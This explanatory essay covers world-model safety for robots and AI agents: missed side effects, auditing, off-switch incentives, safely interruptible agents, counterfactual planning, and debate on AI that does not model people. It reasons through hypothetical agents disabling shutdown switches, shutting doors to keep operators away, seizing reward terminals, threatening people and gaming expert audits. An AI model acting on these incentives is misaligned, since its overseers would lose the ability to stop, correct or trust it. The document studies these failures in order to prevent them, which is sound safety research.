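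The rice task shows that even a high information share isn't enough. A robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. The colour camera showed a spill clearly once it had happened, but couldn't show beforehand whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the arm's finger made this mistake only once.

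Kim and colleagues found a way to reduce each problem without adding a sensor to the robot in use. For the wax, they trained a model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour images still showed little about the temperature, so the filter couldn't estimate how close the wax was to overheating and tended to act too early. On a brightness scale where 0.75 marks the limit, it took over at 0.52 on average, compared with 0.70 for the filter that had an infrared camera.

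For the rice, a stricter threshold was chosen using conformal prediction on 50 recorded spills, with the aim of letting through at most about 12% of spills. The camera-only filter then blocked any action with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could use a limit of 24%. With a full bottle, the robot spilled rice in 14% of trials under either filter. With an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%.

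Both remedies required the researchers to know what could go wrong. They used an infrared camera in training because they knew temperature mattered, and they calibrated the rice filter on spills they caused deliberately. The equivalent for the warehouse would be breaking 50 vases, which nobody would do unless they had already thought of the vase.

### How an auditor would look for omissions

Both kinds of omission are easier to find in a fixed vocabulary if it is small enough to read. An auditor can walk through the ten rooms, list everything the robot could damage, and compare that list with the model's three variables. To find what the goal leaves out, a program can list the variables that appear in no goal or rule and report which of them a plan is likely to change. With the 440-state model, the program would warn that the plan was likely to break a vase, and it would do so before the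 robot moved. The program can't report effects that are missing from the action rules, so the auditor also has to test the actions in the real building.

A latent state gives the auditor no list to read, but the auditor can test one candidate at a time. For the vase, this means recording many pairs of situations that differ only in whether the vase is intact, then comparing the latent states and the predicted values:

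| Do the latent states reliably differ? | Do the predicted values differ? | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The vase is missing from the model |
| Yes | No | The vase is in the model but missing from the goal |
| Yes | Yes | The vase is in both |

A value-equivalent model can easily give the first result, since its training lets it merge situations that have the same expected reward. Even if the latent states differ, the auditor should still check whether the model predicts that driving fast can break the vase, because the rice model could recognise a spill but often failed to predict one.

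Some tests for missing variables don't require the auditor to think of the variable first. Wang and colleagues describe one that estimates a state's value in two ways that depend differently on the past. If the estimates disagree, the state is probably missing information that matters for future reward. However, this test can't find a variable that has no effect on reward.

Ordinary performance tests also miss harm that doesn't affect the task. In *A Relative Ignorability Framework for Decision-Relevant Observability* (2025), an agent learned to cross a four-cell grid without observing a variable called "mode". When the mode had no effect on its moves, the agent scored 9.79, close to the best possible. When one mode reversed every move, it learned the wrong policy. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026) proves that leaving out even one variable needed to predict the next state can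 lower the best achievable score. Omissions that affect the task therefore tend to show up as poor performance. But the vase has no effect on deliveries, so a robot could break any number of vases and still have a perfect delivery record.

A better way to find unexpected harm is to photograph every room before and after a trip and compare the photos. If the model didn't predict a difference, it may lack a variable or a rule. If it did predict the difference but the goal doesn't cover it, someone should decide whether the goal ought to. This method works for both fixed and learned vocabularies, but it catches only visible changes, usually after the damage is done. The auditor should therefore begin in a test area with replaceable objects. Records of past incidents can suggest what to put there, such as Oregon State University's public collection *Negative Side Effects*, which gives the setting,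 place and date of each case.

Learned models might eventually make it easier to find harms that a goal doesn't cover. Klassen and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model with a very large vocabulary may have a predicate for a broken vase even if the person who wrote the goal never thought about vases. A planner could then avoid or report changes that nobody asked for. This works only if the learning algorithm keeps predicates for effects that are irrelevant to the task, but systems such as pix2pred keep only the predicates that improve their plans.

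## Containment by limiting what the agent can represent

An agent can't plan around something its world model doesn't contain, so designers might deliberately leave out its off switch, the operators who press it, or people in general. This could keep a robot from interfering with the switch, though the same kind of gap can also let it break a vase without foreseeing it. Unlike a safety filter, this approach aims to keep the planner from finding the harmful plan at all.

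### What an off switch is worth to a planner

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for 10 steps. After step 5, there is a 0.5 probability that an operator presses a switch that permanently stops the agent. The agent can use its first step to disable the switch, but it earns nothing for that step.

| Plan | Value if the model includes the switch | Value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 | 10 |
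| Disable the switch first | 9 | 9 |

The agent disables the switch if its model includes it. Otherwise, the disabling action looks like a wasted step, so the agent skips it and the operator keeps a working switch. In that case, the agent's real expected reward is 7.5, but its model predicts 10, so the operator's safety depends on the agent's prediction being wrong.

If the operator presses the switch with probability p, the true expected value of carrying on is 10 − 5p, so a fully informed agent disables the switch whenever p is above 0.2. If the task lasts 100 steps and the switch comes after step 50, the threshold falls to 0.02. As tasks get longer, shutdown has to be less likely for the agent to leave the switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) points out that an agent doesn't need a survival instinct to disable its switch, because it can't achieve whatever objective it has once it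 has been switched off.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a standard test. On the direct route to its goal, the agent crosses a tile that freezes it half the time. A button elsewhere disables the tile. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the rewards as 42 points for the direct route if nothing interrupts the agent and 38 for the detour to the button. An agent that doesn't know about interruptions takes the direct route. If a frozen agent earns nothing, an agent that knows about interruptions expects only 21 points from that route, so it goes to the button.

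### When shutdowns appear in the data

A designer can easily leave the off switch out of a hand-written model, and the warehouse robot's model doesn't include it. It is harder to keep the switch out of a model that learns from experience. Training could drop the vase from the learned model because no reward depended on it, but a shutdown cuts off the reward, so training favours representing anything that helps predict a shutdown.

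In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) tested the simplest case in a small grid world. Their agent had no world model, only a table of how much reward each action leads to. It earned 10 points for every step it spent at its workplace. A simulated person could press a button that sent it elsewhere, and the agent could disable the button. An agent trained without interruptions never disabled the button and earned 9,967 points over 1,000 steps. When interruptions began after training, it still didn't disable the button, and its reward fell to 5,655 points.

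This supports the basic idea only for an agent that has stopped learning. Riedl and Harrison warn that hiding the button from the sensors wouldn't be enough if the agent is still learning. The agent might lock a door by chance, find that it then gets more reward, and keep locking the door without ever representing a button.

The same thing can happen in a world model with a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the warehouse operators have to walk through the door between rooms 5 and 6 to reach the switch. The robot stopped halfway in 50 of 100 logged trips with the door open, and in none of 100 trips where it had shut the door behind it. The model has no variable for the switch or for people, but a program that learns the dynamics can still infer that the robot's moves often fail when the door is open. If shutting the door takes one step, the planner again compares 7.5 with 9. The robot shuts the door,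 which keeps the operators away from the switch.

Here door-open is a stand-in variable, meaning that the agent uses it for prediction in place of the variable that the designers left out. An auditor who read only the list of variables would find nothing wrong, but one who also read the learned rules might wonder why an open door makes the wheels fail. If the agent used a latent state instead, there would be no such rule to read.

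Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If an interrupted job earns nothing, working outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, and being outside becomes a proxy for being shut down. They warn that trying to fix this by deleting the interrupted trips from the log is likely to introduce another bias. For example, if operators stop the robot whenever it is about to hit a shelf, the remaining trips would make fast driving near shelves look safe.

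Their own remedy is to treat an interruption as a change in what the agent does, not as an event in the world. Q-learning, a standard learning method, moves its estimate of an action's value towards

reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming the agent will take the best next action, even if an operator then forces it to do something else, so the interruption doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes, so it needs a modification to prevent interruptions from affecting its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The proof covers finite environments where the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. To allow that exploration, the stop signal must sometimes fail at random, though less and less often.

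The same bookkeeping could help the warehouse model. If the log records a stopped robot's action as "stand still", the program learns that standing still changes nothing, and it no longer connects open doors with failed moves. This wouldn't work if an operator cut the power to the wheels while the log kept recording "move left".

### Planning in a deliberately wrong world

To remove the off switch from a learned model, designers first have to find where the model represents it. Byrnes pointed out that such a model might represent being switched off in four unconnected ways, and might relearn any of them after someone deleted it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) avoids the search by leaving the learned part alone and changing the structure around it.

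The design uses two diagrams. The first shows the learning world, where the agent really acts. It has nodes for the state at each time step, each action, and the record of everything observed so far. A machine-learning system uses this record to produce a function L, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.

The second diagram shows the planning world, which the agent builds in its own computer at every step. It starts from the current state, uses L to predict what follows, and adds a reward for each step. The agent finds the policy that earns the most reward in the planning world, then takes that policy's first action in the real world. Designers usually want the two worlds to match as closely as possible, but in counterfactual planning they make them differ in a few chosen places.

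For the stop button, the learning world gets an extra node for the agent's mode, which is either "go" or "stop". Pressing the button sets the mode to "stop", and from then on the agent does nothing. The planning world has no such node. It may contain the button and correctly predict that someone will press it after step 5, but the agent in it keeps working regardless. In the ten-step example, carrying on is therefore worth 10 and disabling the switch is worth 9, just as if the model had no switch. Holtman adds two automatic triggers for the same mode: a limit on running time, and a limit on the total reward the agent expects, since a sudden rise could mean that the agent has become too powerful.

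Holtman's second mechanism is an input terminal through which people can replace the agent's reward function. Suppose the current function gives a reward of 1 for each paperclip. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a new function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ whatever happens. The table shows the rewards over two steps, assuming the agent can make 10 paperclips in the second step either way.

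| Reward function used in the second step | Make paperclips first | Change the function first |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the terminal then supplies | 10 + 10γ | 0 + 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰γ |
| The one in force now | 10 + 10γ | 0 + 10γ |

An agent that plans as in the first row will take over the terminal, and will fight for it even with a 1% chance of winning. In the safer design, the planning world scores all future steps with the current function, so tampering with the terminal only wastes time. People can still change the goal, because the agent builds a new planning world at every step and uses whatever function the terminal supplies then.

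Both mechanisms follow from a general property of the diagrams. If no chain of arrows leads from an action through a given node to a reward, the agent gains nothing by influencing that node. Researchers have proved this property, and Holtman ran small simulations of an agent that behaves exactly like the safer terminal agent. Whether the designs would work in a large learned system is still debated.

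### What the learned part may contain

Designers specify the nodes, and training supplies only L, so the safety of the design depends on what L contains. Holtman assumes that L approximates the agent's environment well for every combination of state and action, including those missing from the record. L should also describe only the environment, while the agent's own decision-making, including its stop mode, belongs in the nodes outside L.

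An agent might still learn about its own computer, by observing it or by reading its design documents online. L could then contain a copy of that computer and predict the robot's movements from the copy, ignoring the action the planner wants to test. Such an L could match the record perfectly, because the computer's output and the robot's action were always the same in the record. But it could bring the stop mechanism back into the planning world, since pressing the button might now stop the copy. To prevent this, Holtman relies on random exploratory actions and a preference for simpler functions, which usually works but isn't guaranteed to.

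An error in L can also restore the agent's incentive to interfere with the button. In the discussion with Byrnes, Holtman gave the example of a model that wrongly predicts that pressing the button will blow up the agent's paperclip factory. The agent would then have a good reason to stop people from pressing the button. Holtman considers such a large error unlikely in a well-trained system.

Even an agent with a latent state could use these designs if its designers can identify a few quantities in its predictions, such as the sensor readings that determine the reward.

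### Other reasons to interfere with the switch

Removing the direct incentive leaves several indirect ones. A planner might find that it could get more paperclips by threatening people until they help. If L predicts people well, it may also predict that threats work better once the agent has blocked their way to the stop button. The agent would then block the button to make its threats work better, even though in the planning world pressing it does nothing to the agent.

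The agent may also destroy the switch or terminal even if it has no interest in what the device does. The safer terminal agent doesn't care about the terminal's signal, but it could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and providing cheaper scrap metal nearby. Similarly, a warehouse robot whose planner has no variable for the switch could knock it off the wall, just as it could break the vase, so the switch should be somewhere the robot never needs to go.

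People in the planning world can also behave oddly because their controls don't work. In one of Holtman's simulations, they have no working terminal, so they end up physically attacking the agent, and this affects what the real agent does.

An agent might also build a second machine to help with its task. The second machine would probably have no stop button, since adding one wouldn't produce more paperclips. Holtman describes stopping such machines as an unsolved problem.

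If the planning world's state is a readable list of physical objects, designers can edit it directly. For example, they could delete some of the weapons people have, so that the agent wouldn't prepare for those weapons and people would be more likely to win a fight. Designers couldn't edit a latent state this way, because it has no list of objects.

### The case for leaving people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, the AI alignment researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant go much further by calling for more work on advanced AI that doesn't model people at all, neither their preferences nor their behaviour.

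Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that independent audits are less reliable when an AI can model the auditors. Suppose an AI designs a transit system, and experts review the design before anyone builds it. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about people, a design that looks good to the experts probably is good. If it also has an accurate model of what experts approve of, the design may look good because the AI optimised it for approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying old exam papers instead of the subject, which makes the exam a worse measure of what a student knows.

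Suppose one design in ten is good, and the experts approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. Half of the approved designs are then good. If the AI's knowledge of the experts raises the approval rate for bad designs to 80%, only 11% of the approved designs are good (0.09 out of 0.81). Since 10% of all designs were good to begin with, the audit now provides almost no information.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a programming error could reverse the sign of an AI's goal. An AI that then tries to leave puzzles unsolved is merely useless, but one that tries to make people miserable could be catastrophic. An AI that models people well is also closer to being able to manipulate them. Very detailed models of people might themselves be able to suffer.

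Proponents of limiting what an agent can represent acknowledge serious difficulties. Much of what people want from AI involves people, and it's hard to specify a task correctly without a model of what the user means. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. The proponents report no experiments to support the arguments for or against this approach.

Garrabrant discussed the proposal in 2021 with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah saw human modelling as a matter of degree that depends mostly on the task, with physics requiring little of it and sales and marketing requiring a lot. They agreed that it also depends on the kind of feedback. If people judge only an AI's results, those results can be fairly independent of people, but if they also judge its reasoning, the AI picks up far more information about them. Shah thought overseeing the reasoning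 was worth giving the AI that extra information.

By then Garrabrant's main reason for the proposal had changed. An overseer might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but would find it much harder to tell whether a system allowed to think about people is helping them or manipulating them.

Shah accepted that a science-only AI somewhat more capable than people could be safer, since it would know too little about them to deceive them. But a far more capable one might want more resources, start learning about the outside world, and quickly learn about people too, without having been trained to act in their interests. Shah considered the usual approach, with human oversight, more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant didn't expect either approach to succeed and wanted researchers to investigate both, because their risks are different. I can't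 settle the disagreement from their conversation, since it depended largely on how well each expected oversight to work.

### Systems that already know about people

This option is not available for systems trained on human writing. *Thoughts on Human Models* observes that an AI trained in a virtual world is much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. The most capable general-purpose agents now run on language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, including text about the purpose of off switches and about what people know, want and fear.

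Researchers now also run language-model agents in the off-switch gridworld, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) counts an agent as safe if it stays indifferent to interruptions. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the instructions describe the layout and the effects of actions but not what makes an action dangerous. Designers can leave a fact out of the instructions, but the model's general knowledge of switches and operators stays in its weights. They can still build narrower systems that do not represent people, such as the warehouse planner, a program that learns Go by playing itself, or a world model trained only on a robot's own recordings.

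### Facts that give away other facts

Even without human text, a capable learner may work out what its designers left out. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, asks how to build an AI that predicts everything well except the contents of one basement. The basement affects the electricity bill, the noise in the kitchen and what the owner buys. To predict those, the AI would probably build something that works as a model of the basement, even if it technically isn't one. The same problem arises in mathematics, where an AI that must never find out whether 333 is prime would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111.

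Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to make such an exclusion last, though a partial one might be good enough in practice. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that exclusions probably would not last, because an AI may find that it has to undo them to do its job. Both arguments are about hypothetical systems, but the example in which the door served as a proxy for the switch shows how the basement problem could arise in a model with only three variables.

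A more expressive vocabulary gives an agent more ways to represent what its designers tried to exclude. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests restricting an AI to the terms of fundamental physics, which would make human psychology harder to model. But people are made of particles, so an AI with enough computing power could still model them in those terms. The essay also asks whether locking an agent's vocabulary would seriously limit what it can learn. It would have to for goals that depend on how people react, because an agent can't reliably reach such goals without a predictive model of those reactions.

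### Ignorance of people and concern for them

A robot that can't represent people can't manipulate them, but it also can't slow down when they are nearby. As a compromise, designers could give a warehouse robot's model a variable for which rooms contain a person, but none for what that person sees, knows or intends. The robot could then follow the rule "never drive fast in a room with a person in it" without being able to represent the beliefs it would need to plan a deception.

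The new variable creates its own risk if the robot learns the variable's dynamics from logs. Operators are always nearby when they press the switch, so a person's presence may predict shutdowns even better than the open door did. The robot could then learn to keep away from people or shut them out. To prevent this, designers could write the rules for the new variable by hand, or record each shutdown as the robot's own choice to stand still.

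*The Off-Switch Game* gives the robot a reason to keep its off switch, rather than limiting what it can represent. The robot is uncertain how much its plan is worth to its owner, and it treats the owner's decision to press the switch as evidence of the plan's worth. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. If it leaves the switch alone and the owner stops only bad plans, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

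If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, the expected value of keeping the switch falls to 5 − 8e, so the robot should keep it as long as the owner is wrong less than 37.5% of the time. A robot that is certain its plan is worth 10 should disable the switch unless the owner never makes mistakes. In either case, the robot has to estimate how reliable the owner's judgement is, which it can't do if its designers have left people out of its model.
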